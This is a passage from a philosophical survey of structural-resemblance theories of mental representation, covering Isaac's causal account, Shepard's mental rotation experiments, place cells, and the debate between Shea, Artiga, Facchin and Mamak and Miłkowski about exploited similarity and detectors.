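Isaac defends his account against Goodman's objection that similarity depends on which respect of comparison matters to someone. For example, a pilot and passengers sort the same suitcases differently. On Isaac's account, a causal process fixes the respect of comparison regardless of what matters to anyone. A check-in scale responds to weight but not colour, so the order of its readings matches the order of the suitcases' weights, whoever is at the desk.

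Goodman's coins are a harder case for the causal account. Two coins from the same mint resemble each other, but neither caused the other, so the account correctly implies that neither represents the other. However, the die that stamped a coin did cause the coin's pattern, and the relations among the coin's ridges match those among the die's grooves. The account would then imply that every coin represents its die, which would be odd. Tree rings raise the same problem, since in dry places a wetter year produces a wider ring.

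One can reply that causal similarity answers only the content question, and that a further condition, such as a role in guiding behaviour, answers the status question. This version of the theory is more defensible and fits Isaac's interest in how inner states guide behaviour, but it no longer rests on a single assumption.

The philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen made the further condition explicit in his 2008 book *Scientific Representation*, where he holds that nothing represents unless someone uses, makes or takes it to stand for something. A pebble can represent a parked car while somebody explains an accident, but it stops representing the car once the explanation is over. If this is true of everything that represents, a pattern in the brain does not represent anything by virtue of its causes alone.

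Van Fraassen similarly thinks that a full theory of measurement has to mention the intentions of the scientist who developed the procedure. Isaac (2014), in *Structural Realism for Secondary Qualities*, replies in a footnote that perceptual systems developed their procedures over evolutionary time, so something like selective pressure replaces intentions. This removes the need for an interpreter, because natural selection has no thoughts whose content we would then have to explain. But the account then relies on what the mapping did for the organism's ancestors, as well as on the causal process that links the present stimulus to the present vehicle.

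One could also reply that rules for scientific models don't apply to minds. Callender and Cohen, in *There Is No Special Problem About Scientific Representation*, argue that scientific representation is a special case of a more general notion, and that theories of the general notion apply to it directly. If they are right, van Fraassen's examples show how people pass content on to pebbles and equations, and a theory of how people come to have content doesn't have to account for them. A defender of van Fraassen could still insist that brains contain no representations. The best answer is that psychological explanations that rely on such representations have succeeded, so it matters whether those explanations use similarity in the way Isaac thinks.

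### Mental rotation

Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, confirms that many psychologists, as well as philosophers, have explained mental representation by isomorphism or abstract structural resemblance. Isaac makes the stronger claim that the similarity psychologists have in mind is causally induced.

Roger Shepard's experiments are the obvious test of this. In *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, Shepard and Metzler (1971) showed eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings each. Every drawing showed a rigid arm made of ten cubes, with three right-angled bends. Subjects pulled a right-hand lever if the two drawings showed the same shape and a left-hand lever if they did not. In half of the pairs the shapes were mirror images, so that subjects could not answer correctly by spotting a feature that only one shape had. In the matching pairs, the two views differed by a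 rotation of 0 to 180 degrees, in steps of 20.

Subjects took about one second to recognise a matching pair at 0 degrees and between four and six seconds at 180 degrees, depending on the person. Response time increased linearly with angle for every subject, with no significant curve. Shepard and Metzler estimated the average speed of this "mental rotation" at roughly 60 degrees a second. A person who took one second at 0 degrees and six seconds at 180 degrees would have rotated at about 36 degrees a second. Subjects pulled the wrong lever only 3.2 per cent of the time.

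In some matching pairs, one drawing was simply turned on the page. In others, the object had turned about a vertical axis, which changes the lengths of the drawing's parts and the angles between them. Subjects took no longer to match pairs turned in depth than pairs turned on the page. The times therefore followed the angle between the solid objects and not the amount of change in the flat drawings. By their own account, the subjects saw the drawings as solid objects and imagined one of them turning until it lined up with the other.

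This is strong evidence that some inner process passes through stages in the same order as a turning object. Geoffrey Hinton accepted that the intermediate inner states correspond to intermediate orientations. He added that, as Shepard recognised, these states need not be laid out in space like the object.

The experiment gives less support to the causal half of Isaac's view. Isaac acknowledged in 2019 that Shepard had no theory of the mechanism that produced the mapping. There was certainly some causal connection, because changing the angle changed the response time. But the response times matched the angle between the depicted objects, which had never reflected light into anyone's eye. A computer had generated the drawings, so nobody needed to build the arms of cubes they showed.

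Shepard and Chipman's 1970 study, in which they called second-order resemblance "second-order isomorphism", has a similar gap. They asked people to judge how alike fifteen American states are in shape, once from the names alone and once with the outlines in view. The two sets of judgements agreed closely. This shows that people's mental images of the states keep the relations they perceive when they look at the outlines. It does not by itself show that either set of judgements matches a relation among the outlines that could be specified without asking people.

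### Shapes, edges and colours

Vision research fits Isaac's description better. In 1998 the computer scientist Shimon Edelman proposed that a visual system represents a shape by how similar it is to a few reference shapes. In a made-up example with a horse and a car as references, a zebra might produce the responses (0.9, 0.1), a camel (0.6, 0.1) and a van (0.1, 0.8). The camel is then 0.3 from the zebra and about 0.86 from the van, which is a sensible placement. The system needs no reference camel to do this, and it doesn't have to divide the camel into legs, neck and hump first. Edelman describes the result as a second-order isomorphism between the shapes and the inner states they induce. Because the shapes cause the inner states, his proposal includes the causal link that was missing from the rotation study.

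He still needs a way to say which shapes are similar in the world. A horse has four legs like a table and a rounded body like a seal, and some geometric measures would put it closer to the table, others closer to the seal. If the system's own responses defined the similarity of the shapes, its inner distances would be guaranteed to match, and the match would be uninformative. A researcher has to define distances between shapes independently, for instance by how much bending and stretching it takes to turn one outline into another, and then check whether the inner distances match.

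Hubel and Wiesel's work on cats is the best case for Isaac, because they knew the pathway from the scene to the cortex before they knew which features the cells responded to. The lens projects an image onto the retina, and nerve fibres carry the signals side by side through a relay station in the middle of the brain to the cortex. Isaac compares this to proving that a structure-preserving map exists before knowing which structures it preserves. He makes the same point about cameras, where the paths of light rays correspond to the straight lines a geometer would draw to work out a projection.

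Philosophers of neuroscience describe the field's ordinary usage similarly. According to *Anxiety about the internal*, the standard idea is that a representation has a value for each feature the system causally registers, not that it is simply structurally isomorphic to what it represents. Which features those are is an open question in perception research.

Isaac finds the same division of labour across the study of the senses, where researchers describe how experiences are ordered, how their physical causes are ordered, and the process that links the two. In colour science, researchers establish the two orders through separate experiments. They have people match patches of light to find out which colours look alike, and they use instruments to measure what proportion of each wavelength a surface reflects. The vision scientist Davida Teller objected to philosophers who identify colours with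 reflectances, arguing that researchers need separate concepts to study the mappings between them. Smell is less well understood, and researchers are still working out the order of smells and the order of their chemical causes at the same time.

Isaac's claim about practice therefore holds for much of sensory science but is doubtful for the study of imagery. Shepard's results would have been just as interesting if the pathway that produced them had been very different from anything he expected.

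### Sensations as measurements

Isaac's 2014 paper develops the causal idea by comparing perception to a measuring instrument. A column of mercury rises as it gets warmer, but its height gives a number only after someone marks a zero and a unit on the glass, which Isaac calls calibration. Someone who reads 50 degrees on a thermometer in Anchorage and 11 on one in Saskatoon may wrongly conclude that Anchorage is warmer if they overlook that the first is in Fahrenheit and the second in Celsius.

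The senses recalibrate themselves. If a person holds ice in one hand for five minutes and then puts both hands in a bucket of water, the water feels warmer to the hand that held the ice. In 1615, Giovanfrancesco Sagredo wrote to Galileo that well water is colder in winter than in summer, although it feels warmer. He needed a thermometer to find this out because people do not notice their own calibration. According to Isaac, neither hand is mistaken, because a sensation of warmth indicates how a temperature compares with a baseline, and the two hands have different baselines.

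This makes the causal account more plausible, because the link between a particular sensation and a particular temperature is not stable. The same temperature can cause different sensations, and different temperatures can cause the same one, but their order persists as long as the calibration does. The physiologist Johannes Müller had earlier proposed a related idea, that the quality of a sensation depends on the nerve and not on what stimulates it. Pressing on a closed eye, for example, makes a person see light. *Realism without tears II* (2020) concludes that the qualities of experience do not reveal the nature of their causes, but that experience may still preserve the causes' structure.

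Isaac distinguishes a measuring scale's representational structure, which stays the same however the instrument is calibrated, from its artifactual structure, which changes with the calibration. The alphabetical order of the Greek letters that label brain waves is artifactual, because it doesn't match the order of the waves' frequencies, which from fastest to slowest is gamma, beta, alpha, theta, delta. Some of the structure in the order of colours is artifactual too. Two surfaces can reflect different mixtures of wavelengths and look identical, and no known physical opposition corresponds to the apparent opposition between yellow and blue. But Isaac thinks some of that structure is representational, since a small change in the light reaching the eye produces a small change in the colour a person sees.

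He also claims, unnecessarily, that colour vision would still measure surfaces if none of the relations among colours matched anything physical. He says that a phrenologist who consistently sorts bumps on the skull is measuring them, even if the categories mean nothing. He may be right, but if colour vision preserves only "same" and "different", similarity no longer explains anything, because a set of detectors, each triggered by one kind of surface, would do as well.

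### The object, the light and the retina

Causes come in chains. Sunlight bounces off a tomato, enters the eye, changes the cells of the retina and sends signals through several stages to the cortex. Each stage hands on structure to the next, so the cortical pattern stands in causally induced correspondences with the tomato, with the light and with the retina. People see the tomato. If causal induction were the whole story, they would be representing all of these at once. (For a language model the chain is longer still, since it passes through the people who wrote the text.)

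The best reply is that inner states match some stages of the causal process better than others. Suppose a sheet of white paper in deep shade reflects 80 per cent of the 100 units of light that fall on it, and a lump of coal in the sun reflects 5 per cent of 2,000 units. The paper sends 80 units to the eye and the coal sends 100, but the paper looks white and the coal looks black. The order of the inner states therefore matches the order of the surfaces' reflectances rather than the order of the amounts of light reaching the eye. Isaac quotes the vision scientist Brian Wandell, who found that an object's appearance generally follows the surface's tendency to reflect light "somewhat better" than the light arriving at the eye. Mental rotation also supports this reply, because the response times followed the solid objects rather than the drawings.

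The speaker in a talk announced by Rutgers (2009) similarly argued that a kind of homomorphism helps to identify the tree, rather than the sunlight or the neurons, as what a person sees. In his doctoral thesis, *The informational content of perceptual experience*, Isaac (2010) generalizes this idea. He suggests that the content of a perception is the one state of the world that it represents most effectively, and that a perception is in error when that state differs from the one that caused it. He defines "effectively" using information theory.

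The measure can't simply be the amount of information. By the data processing inequality, the last link in a chain never carries more information about a distant link than about a nearer one, provided each link depends only on the one before it. Choosing the link with the most information would therefore never select the tomato over the retina, and would usually select the retina, because some information is usually lost on the way.

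The example of the paper and the coal is also weaker evidence than it seems. The eye receives light from the whole scene, and the paper is bright compared with the other things in the shade, while the coal is dark compared with the other things in the sun. The inner order therefore matches a more complicated relation in the light, "sends more light, compared with its surroundings, than". It has to match something in the light, because the brain has no other access to the surfaces. A defender of Isaac can reply that the relation between the surfaces is simpler and continues to fit across a wider range of scenes. But the fit is imperfect. In the matching experiments that Wandell describes, people's colour matches did not compensate completely for a change in lighting. So structure gives a reason to prefer the tomato to any simple property of the light, but no decisive reason to prefer it to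 every property of the light.

### Imagined and future things

A causal theory has trouble explaining how someone can picture a situation that has not affected their brain, such as a holiday flat as it will be next week, or how a room would look with the sofa on the other side.

The causal account does better here than it may first appear, because the process induces a whole mapping. A thermometer that has never been above 30 degrees still has a mark for 35, and if somebody warms the bulb with a match, the mercury at that mark still means 35. Similarly, an inner state could get its place in an order from past encounters with the world and keep it when the brain produces the state on its own. The imagined sofa would correspond to a possible position because seeing a sofa there would have produced a similar state. This explanation also fits Shepard and Metzler's subjects, who had spent their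 lives watching real objects turn.

The mapping may have originated in evolution, before the individual was born. Shepard (1994), in *Perceptual-cognitive universals as reflections of the world*, argues that minds which evolved in a world governed by certain principles may come to reflect those principles. His example is the motion of rigid objects. Three numbers specify an object's position and three more specify its orientation, so each possible placement is a point in a six-dimensional space, and the simplest movement between two placements is the most direct path between their points. If natural selection built this space into the brain, the movements of objects long ago are among the causes of its structure. A person could use it to anticipate the path of a ball before it is thrown.

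Evolution explains general structure much better than particular contents. It might give people a space for representing the movements of any solid object, but not an idea of next Tuesday's dental appointment. Combining familiar elements would cover many of the remaining cases, such as a dragon, which is roughly a large lizard with wings. This helps less with prime numbers, which never caused anything and are not obviously made of parts that did. Isaac can reasonably limit his theory to perception and the kinds of imagination that draw on it.

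### Correspondences that do no work

The brain contains many causally induced correspondences that make no difference to what an animal does. When a person looks at a picture, active parts of the visual cortex receive more oxygen-rich blood, in a pattern that a scanner can record. The picture causes this pattern and shares structure with it. A scientist can use the correspondence to study the brain, but the person does not use it to see. *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* notes that in many cases a clear isomorphism exists but the use of the representations does not rely on it. On a purely causal account, the pattern of blood flow would represent the picture, just as the neural activity does.

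Charles Gallistel avoids this by making use part of the definition. In 1990 he called a representation a "functioning isomorphism", and in a 2009 book with Adam King he wrote of functioning homomorphisms, which need not be one-to-one. A causal process, such as sensing, maps things in the world onto inner symbols. The brain then operates on the symbols in ways that match relations among the things, and the results guide the animal's behavior.

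Desert ants show what the extra condition adds. An ant looking for food keeps a running total of the distances and directions it has walked. If it walks 30 metres east and then 40 metres north, the total puts the nest 50 metres to the south-west, and the ant heads straight there. When experimenters move an ant that is about to go home, it walks the distance and direction that would have taken it home from where they picked it up. The ant's steps produce the running total, which then guides it. The ant's energy reserves also shrink with every metre it walks, so their level matches the order of the distances too, but the ant does not use them to find its way home. Isaac's restriction allows both correspondences, but Gallistel's allows only the running total as a guide to where the nest is.

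Isaac could answer that he always had behaviour in mind, since he set out to justify explanations of how inner states guide it. He could then keep causal origin as the source of content and let use determine which states are representations. But use would also take over part of the role he gave to causes. Use distinguished "is warmer than" from the relation based on odd and even spikes, and it could help identify the tomato as what is represented in the chain from tomato to retina, because people reach for tomatoes and not for patches of light. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins* (2025) places Dretske, Shea and others in a tradition that considers a vehicle's effects as well as its causes, and warns that loose standards for mapping a system's states onto a computation may admit too many claims about what the system represents.

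Gallistel's condition also raises the question of whether the causal origin is still needed. Suppose a freak accident gave the right running total to an ant that hadn't walked anywhere. The total would steer the ant home just as well, and its correspondence to the position of the nest would explain why the ant arrived. A causal theorist has to say that the ant was merely lucky and that its inner state did not represent the way home, which someone who cares mainly about use would find hard to accept.

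## Similarity that a system uses

The main rival to Isaac's causal restriction starts from cases like the ant that gets home using an accidental running total. It counts a structural correspondence as a source of content only if the correspondence is exploited, meaning that a system relies on it and succeeds at a task partly because of it. A vehicle's causes may explain how an exploited correspondence came about, but on this view the vehicle has its content because of what the correspondence does for the system.

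The idea of a system using similarity comes from ordinary maps. Whether a traveller reaches the station depends partly on whether the layout of their map matches the streets. But nobody reads the maps in a brain, so a theory has to explain what it means for a brain to rely on such a correspondence.

### Behaviour in place of a reader

In 2004 Gerard O'Brien and Jonathan Opie proposed that a vehicle needs an interpretation, and that this consists in the vehicle's effects on how the system behaves towards the thing represented. On their view, if a pattern in a rat's brain shares the structure of a maze and guides the rat through it, that guidance is the interpretation, and no interpreter has to read the pattern.

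Artiga lists O'Brien and Opie among those who require a system to use the correspondence, while Shea lists them among those who think, against the common view, that a bare correspondence can be the basis of content. Both descriptions fit if the resemblance determines what the vehicle represents, and its effects on behaviour determine only whether it is a representation. But a pattern that resembles the maze also resembles countless other things, especially as O'Brien and Opie require only some elements and some relations to match. The effects on behaviour must therefore also help determine which of these things the pattern represents. It would represent the maze, rather than some constellation of the same shape, because the rat is running through the maze.

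### Place cells

The standard example of an exploited correspondence comes from the rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky discovered that some neurons there, now called place cells, fire mainly when the rat is in one area. In a square box, one place cell might fire when the rat is in the top right-hand corner, and another when it is halfway down the left side. An experimenter who records enough place cells can work out where the rat is.

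So far, these cells could just be a set of detectors. A rat could link the cell for the top right-hand corner with a lever there, and so learn that pressing the lever produces food, without using any relation between place cells. The cells are also not laid out like a map, since two neighbouring cells are hardly more likely than any other two to correspond to neighbouring places.

Co-activation between cells matches the distance between places. Cells for places that are close together tend to activate each other, while cells for places far apart do not. The rat probably acquires these links by exploring, because walking from one place to the next makes the cells for those places fire in quick succession, which strengthens the connection between them.

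When the rat rests or sleeps, its place cells also fire in sequences that do not depend on where it is. Some sequences repeat a route the rat has already taken. Others occur before the rat sets off, and Artiga describes how the cells fire in the same order when the rat later walks the route. These advance sequences tend to lead to places with food, including places where the rat has only seen the food. Philosophers call such activity "offline" because the rat's present surroundings are not driving it.

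Suppose a rat can reach food by a 3-metre route or a 4-metre route. To plan offline, its brain could start from the cell for its current position and let activity pass from each cell to the cells linked to it. The sequence for the shorter route might reach the food's cell in 60 milliseconds and the sequence for the longer one in 80 (these figures are invented). If the brain selects whichever sequence finishes first, the rat takes the shorter route without trying both. The brain would be using the time activity takes to pass between cells in place of the distance between locations. In most detailed models, activity instead spreads outwards from the food's cell along many routes at once, but it still depends on the links between cells.

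The firing sequences are well established, but the claim that rats choose routes by comparing them is a hypothesis, which Shea considers supported by current evidence. In a review of his book, the philosopher Elisabeth Camp distinguished three ways a rat might use its place cells, and Shea agreed in his 2022 reply that more detail is needed to conclude that the cells amount to a map. *Neural Representations Unobserved* argues that nobody has yet observed a structural representation in brain activity at any scale. Place cells therefore clearly illustrate what exploiting a correspondence would involve, but they are weaker evidence that brains do it.

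### Similarity as a cause of success

In *Structural representations*, Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017) treat reliance on similarity as causal. They use the philosopher James Woodward's theory of causation, on which X causes Y if, in some background conditions, an intervention on X alone would change Y. On their account, a system exploits the structural similarity between vehicle and target if increasing the degree of similarity would improve the system's performance at its task and decreasing it would worsen that performance.

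Gładziejewski and Miłkowski illustrate this with an imagined experiment. A rat learns a maze, and a scientist then distorts the links among its place cells so that they match the maze less well. If the rat was exploiting the match, it should become worse at finding food. They claim only that greater similarity improves performance within a certain range, because a map that reproduced every pebble would be slow to use, and a statistical model that fits past data too closely makes poor predictions.

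Gładziejewski and Miłkowski argue that the structure of the rat's brain determines what the rat does, but that whether this succeeds also depends on the maze. This is their reply to the objection that, since the scientist in this experiment changes only the brain, the cause of success must be the brain's structure and not its similarity to the maze. The two routes to the food show why they are right. Suppose the scientist slows the 60-millisecond sequence to 90 milliseconds. The rat now takes the 4-metre route, which is a mistake. But if someone also moves the walls so that the 3-metre route becomes 5 metres long, the same change to the brain leads the rat to the shorter route. We could therefore predict whether the rat would do better or worse if we knew how the change affected the match between brain and maze, but not if we knew only how the brain had changed.

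The example also raises a difficulty for Gładziejewski and Miłkowski, who expect performance to fall in proportion to the loss of similarity. Slowing the 60-millisecond sequence to 70 milliseconds would not affect this choice, since 70 is still less than 80. The ratio of the durations would no longer match the ratio of the distances, but the choice depends only on their order, which would still match. Performance might still decline gradually over hundreds of choices, if some were between routes of almost equal length. But nobody can measure the relevant degree of similarity until they know which relation among the vehicles the brain uses.

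### A relation that the brain responds to

Shea makes this relation central to his account. He notes that Newman's trick also applies to relations inside the system, since for any relation in the world we can define a relation among the neurons that matches it.

To exclude such cases, Shea restricts both relations. A structural correspondence between a relation V on the vehicles and a relation H in the world is exploitable by a system only if

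1. the system's processing is systematically sensitive to V, and
2. H, and the things it relates, matter to the system, given the tasks it has to perform.

The correspondence is exploited if it also directly explains how the system performs those tasks. For Shea, the tasks are typically to produce outcomes that learning or natural selection has stabilised.

Place cells meet both conditions if the planning hypothesis is true. Activity spreads along the links between cells, so the brain's processing is sensitive to co-activation. Distance matters to an animal looking for a short route to food. Co-activation of two cells then represents that their places are close together. Before the rat explores a new box, each cell may already respond to its own place, but co-activation has no exploitable correspondence with distance until exploration has built up the links.

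Suppose, by contrast, that place cells differed in colour, and that two cells had similar colours exactly when their places were close together. Similarity in colour would then match distance just as well as co-activation does. A scientist with a microscope could use it to reconstruct the layout of the box, but the rat could not, because nothing in its brain responds to the colour of a neuron. If someone dyed all the cells the same colour without affecting their firing, the rat would plan exactly as before. In Shea's view, the correspondence between colour and distance therefore contributes nothing to what the cells represent.

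The primary visual cortex may be a real case of similarity that the brain does not use. It is the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, and its neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring parts of the scene. This layout looks more like a map than anything in the hippocampus does. But cells that deal with neighbouring parts of the scene need many connections with each other, and long connections use more energy, so the layout may exist only because it saves wiring. Artiga points out that if this is the whole explanation, moving some of the cells while keeping their connections would not harm vision. The brain would then not be exploiting the correspondence between the layout and the scene.

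Shea uses the alarm calls of vervet monkeys to show that useful signals can also have a structure that the animals don't use. Vervets have different calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually found higher up than leopards, and leopards higher up than snakes, so we can define a relation among the calls that matches this order. But a vervet that hears the eagle call responds to that call alone, and would respond in the same way if the other two did not exist. The monkeys use the correlation between each call and its predator, but not the relation among the calls.

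Together the two conditions answer much of the triviality objection, since nobody can choose either relation after the fact. But Shea's account depends on facts about a system's inner workings that are hard to obtain for a brain, and on an independent account of what the system's tasks are.

### The objection from detectors

Many philosophers hoped that this kind of account would also separate real representations from mere detectors. They had in mind a challenge from William Ramsey, who argued in 2007 that anyone who calls an inner state a representation has to show that it works as one. He thought detectors fail this challenge because they only pass on causes. Facchin's *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge* gives the example of a gun's firing pin. The pin's position indicates whether someone has pulled the trigger, and gunmakers include the pin for that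 reason, but nobody thinks a gun contains representations. Ramsey thought inner models, which share the structure of what they model, meet the challenge. One of his examples is a toy car with an S-shaped groove inside it. As the car moves, a rudder follows the groove and turns the wheels, so the car can follow an S-shaped road.

Morgan argues that detectors and structural representations are not separate kinds, because every detector is also a structural representation. For example, the states of a thermostat's strip are ordered in the same way as the temperatures that produce them. Even a detector with only two states has some structure. Morgan compares a car's oil warning light with its fuel gauge, and argues that the light also measures something, though it distinguishes fewer conditions. He concludes that Gallistel's functioning homomorphisms are practically the same as Dretske's states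 with the function of indicating something. As evidence, he cites the internal clocks of plants and animals, which keep time with day and night and which both Gallistel and Dretske count as representations.

Morgan is right that every detector has some kind of structure, but he concludes too quickly that every detector uses it. Gallistel requires that the brain operate on its inner symbols, which Morgan regards as a difference of emphasis. It is more than that for the desert ant, because the ant's brain must add up the stages of the walk correctly for the running total to be useful, whereas the oil light's two states never combine.

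Gregory Nirshberg and Lawrence Shapiro agree with Morgan that detectors meet the definition, and see only a difference of degree between the two kinds. Morgan is willing to count simple detectors as representations, though not as distinctively mental ones. Facchin also accepts that detectors meet the definition, but holds that they do not represent, and therefore that sharing a structure with the world and using it is not enough for representation.

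Facchin directs his argument at what he considers the most demanding account, which Gładziejewski developed in earlier papers. On that account, a vehicle represents a target if the vehicle is structurally similar to the target, a system exploits this similarity to guide its actions, the vehicle can work without current causal contact with the target, and the system can detect the vehicle's errors. Facchin claims that some detectors meet all four conditions. One of his examples is a robot whose artificial neural networks compared the input from each of its senses with predictions based on its other senses. The motors could start only when the two differed. The robot learned to find a reward at one end of a T-shaped maze even though no causal chain connected it with the reward at the start of each trial.

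Facchin then describes an imaginary smoke alarm that meets the conditions without seeming to represent anything. After some fires go out, heavy, poisonous smoke stays near the floor, where a sensor on the ceiling cannot detect it. An engineer adds a capacitor, which stores electricity, to the alarm's circuit. It charges while the fire burns and then slowly releases its charge, which keeps the alarm ringing. A longer fire leaves more charge in the capacitor and more smoke near the floor, so the charge corresponds to the amount of smoke even though the capacitor has no contact with the smoke. The engineer also adds a timer and a heat-sensitive strip, which switch the alarm off if the temperature has not risen within a certain time, because the alarm is then probably false. Facchin says the capacitor is still only a kind of battery.

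The case depends on whether the alarm really exploits a similarity. Facchin argues that it does, based on the order of events in time. If a room is cool, then warm, then hot, a thermostat's strip has to go through the three matching states in the same order and at the same intervals. Otherwise, its state is wrong at some moment and the thermostat malfunctions. He infers that every working detector relies on a match in time between the sequence of its own states and the sequence of states it detects.

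The inference is doubtful. The sequences match because the strip is in the right state at each moment, and no part of the thermostat needs to register that one state came after another. To show that the timing contributes something of its own, someone would have to disturb the match in timing while keeping each state correct, which is impossible. On Shea's account, a relation that makes no difference to later processing is not exploited. The same applies to the capacitor if the alarm responds only to whether there is enough charge at the time. Facchin's alarm is a good reason not to treat contactless operation and error detection as marks of representation, but it doesn't show that detectors use relations.

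### The cricket that hears bats

Artiga thinks that the two sides mean different things by "using a structure". He distinguishes the meanings using the cricket's ear cell, which is on when there is ultrasound and off when there is not. The cell's two states are related, since it fires perhaps 50 times as fast when it is on, and so are the two conditions outside, since the frequency of the bat's call is perhaps 20,000 times that of ordinary background noise. The cell and the sounds therefore have a very simple structural correspondence.

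On Artiga's loosest definition, vehicles with a relation among them form a structural representation in a system if

1. they correspond structurally to things in the world and a relation among those things, and
2. this correspondence explains how the system uses the *vehicles* to succeed at a task.

The cricket's cell meets both conditions. The cricket uses each state of the cell to decide whether to flee, and it flees at the right times because the states match the sounds. Artiga grants that if this is what structural representation means, Morgan and the other critics are probably right.

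He then changes the second condition so that the correspondence has to explain how the system uses both the vehicles and the relation among them. This is closer to how people use maps. A traveller from Paris to Berlin needs to know which dot is which city, but also relies on the distances between the dots. The cricket's cell no longer qualifies, because the cricket responds to ultrasound but never to how it compares with other noise.

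Artiga supports this with a test from Gładziejewski and Miłkowski and from Shea. If a closer match between the inner relation and the outer one makes success more likely, and a poorer match less likely, that is evidence that the system uses the relation. Suppose someone injects crickets with a substance that makes the cell fire 100 times as fast when it is on as when it is off, instead of 50 times, without changing when it is on or off. The relation between the two states would change, but the crickets would escape from bats as often as before.

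Consider a cell whose firing rate varies with the brightness of light. Artiga argues that we could describe it by listing, for each brightness, the firing rate it causes and the effect of that rate on the rest of the system. Reassigning the rates among the brightnesses would make no difference as long as each rate still had the right effect for its brightness. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski make the same point about a thermostat's strip. Its shape at 33 degrees could be closer to its shape at 17 than to its shape at 34, and the thermostat would still work if each shape switched the furnace correctly.

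This is true of a system that works like a list, but many systems don't work that way. In an ordinary thermostat, a shape's effect depends on how far the strip has bent towards the contact, so an engineer could not scramble the shapes without rebuilding the switch. An eye that detects an edge by subtracting one cell's firing rate from its neighbour's would also fail if the rates were scrambled. Artiga's test therefore gives different results for similar detectors, depending on how their signals are used afterwards. That seems right, but it means nobody can tell from a cell's responses alone whether it is part of a structural representation.

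### Sensitivity, richness and offline use

Requiring that a system use the relation excludes the cricket's cell, but Artiga thinks the requirement still admits mechanisms that are too simple. When bees learn that yellow flowers contain nectar, a connection forms between their inner state for yellow and their inner state for sugar. This connection is useful because it matches a lasting connection between yellow petals and nectar. If a child paints the flowers in a garden pink, the bees will learn to associate pink with nectar, and they will do badly when the paint comes off. The mechanism meets the requirement because a poorer match leads to less food, but it might consist of only two connected detectors. Artiga considers three ways to make the definition stricter.

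Shea's sensitivity requirement is that some part of the system must respond to the relation between the vehicles. Ordinary associations probably have no such part, but Artiga describes a proposed mechanism in vision that does. When someone looks at a yellow circle and a green square, different parts of the brain process colour and shape, so something has to keep track of which colour goes with which shape. One hypothesis is that neurons for properties of the same object fire in synchrony. In an experiment on a macaque, two cells fired in synchrony when a single bar crossed the areas they respond to, and out of synchrony when two separate bars did. Other neurons could detect the synchrony, because they respond most when signals arrive together.

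Synchrony can only indicate that two properties belong to the same object. Artiga takes a further condition from Gallistel, that the system should use the structure richly, meaning that it performs several mathematical operations on the vehicles. Some insects appear to meet this condition when they return to a source of food. They store a view of the landmarks around it, compare this with what they see later, and move to reduce the difference. Models of this process involve subtraction, averaging and ratios.

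The last condition is offline use, as when the rat plans a route to food it cannot currently see. If the rat's map works as the hypothesis describes, it meets all the conditions.

Artiga doubts that even this strictest definition identifies a distinctive kind of representation. Detectors also depend on structural correspondences in the loose sense, and many people think detectors barely represent at all. The rat's map may therefore be a convincing example because of something detectors lack, such as offline use. An animal that can deal with out-of-sight food seems to need an inner stand-in for it, whatever the stand-in's structure. Artiga also objects that the conditions do not reliably occur together. A daily clock can keep time for several days without light, so a detector can work offline, and a system can perform many operations on its vehicles without using the relations between them.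 If the conditions occur separately so easily, a definition that combines them may be only a list of impressive abilities.

Artiga's first doubt has more force against some claims than others. Offline planning and structural correspondence can both help explain the rat's success, because a rat that planned with a badly distorted map would plan badly. Artiga accepts this, but objects that the correspondence doesn't explain why the map counts as a representation. This objection concerns the status question introduced earlier, and he explicitly leaves theories of content aside. Someone could agree that offline use makes the rat's map a representation and still hold that the exploited correspondence determines what it represents, namely that one place is near another. The doubt about whether the conditions cluster is also mainly a problem for people who want structural representation to be a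 single scientific category.

Defenders can also reply that they never needed to separate detectors from representations. They can treat map-like use as sufficient for representation but not necessary, and they can allow the correspondence to be as rough as the task permits. Their view would then be compatible with intermediate cases, and with the cricket's cell representing ultrasound in some other way. This is a reasonable answer to Nirshberg and Shapiro, but not to Facchin, who presents the smoke alarm as meeting the sufficient conditions while representing nothing.

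### Checking one correspondence against another

In *Meaning from matching*, Mamak and Miłkowski (2025) try to explain what representation requires beyond similarity by looking at how several correspondences work together. They hold that a mechanism represents only if it refers to a target, identifies some of the target's characteristics, and evaluates the information it has about the target. A typewriter doesn't meet the last condition, because it responds to every key but cannot respond to whether the typed sentence is true. To evaluate information, a mechanism needs at least two sources that it can compare.

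Their basic notion is a classification, which consists of some physical items, some types, and a relation that determines which items belong to which types. One of their examples is a program that reads typed pages. One classification sorts the marks on the page by shape, and another sorts the program's stored codes by letter. Every code comes from a mark, and every shape goes with a letter. The two classifications match perfectly if, for every code and every shape,

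the mark that the code comes from has that shape if and only if the code belongs to the letter that goes with that shape.

So a mark has the shape of an "e" exactly when the program has stored it as an "e". Because real marks are smudged and real categories are vague, Mamak and Miłkowski allow a partial version, which they call an infocorrespondence. It requires the condition to hold only for some items and types, and lets items belong to a type to a degree.

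A network of such correspondences lets a system check one against another. Suppose a smudged mark looks like a "c", but the letters before it are "tabl". A program that compares the mark's shape with the spelling can change the "c" to an "e". Mamak and Miłkowski think brains do something similar on a large scale, sorting the same neural activity in several ways at once and using disagreements to find errors. On their account, content affects what the system does because the system responds to whether its sources agree.

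This gives a principled reason to exclude the cricket's cell. The cell may switch on when there is no bat, but if nothing in the cricket compares the cell's signal with another source, the cricket cannot respond to the mistake as a mistake. This is a better reason than lack of richness, which would exclude the cell only because the cricket does little arithmetic with its signals. However, the partial correspondences are so easy to find that requiring them excludes very little. Nearly all the exclusions come from requiring a comparison, so Artiga could repeat his doubt and say that the comparison, rather than the shared structure, makes the mechanism representational.

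Facchin's alarm is also difficult for this account because it has two sources of information about the fire, and its heat-sensitive strip can overrule its smoke sensor when they disagree. This looks like a simple form of evaluation. Mamak and Miłkowski could answer that a representational mechanism has to change an agent's readiness to act, and that a smoke alarm is not an agent. But then the requirement of agency excludes the alarm, rather than the requirement of a network of correspondences.

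## How similarity could fix one content and allow for error

Suppose a rat plans its route by relying on a structural correspondence between its place cells and a maze. A theory of content still has to explain why the cells represent that maze and not another with the same layout, and how they could misrepresent it. These demands for determinacy and error are hard to meet together. If a vehicle represents whatever matches its structure, then any change in the structure changes what it represents, so it can never be mistaken.

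### Seven days in a ring

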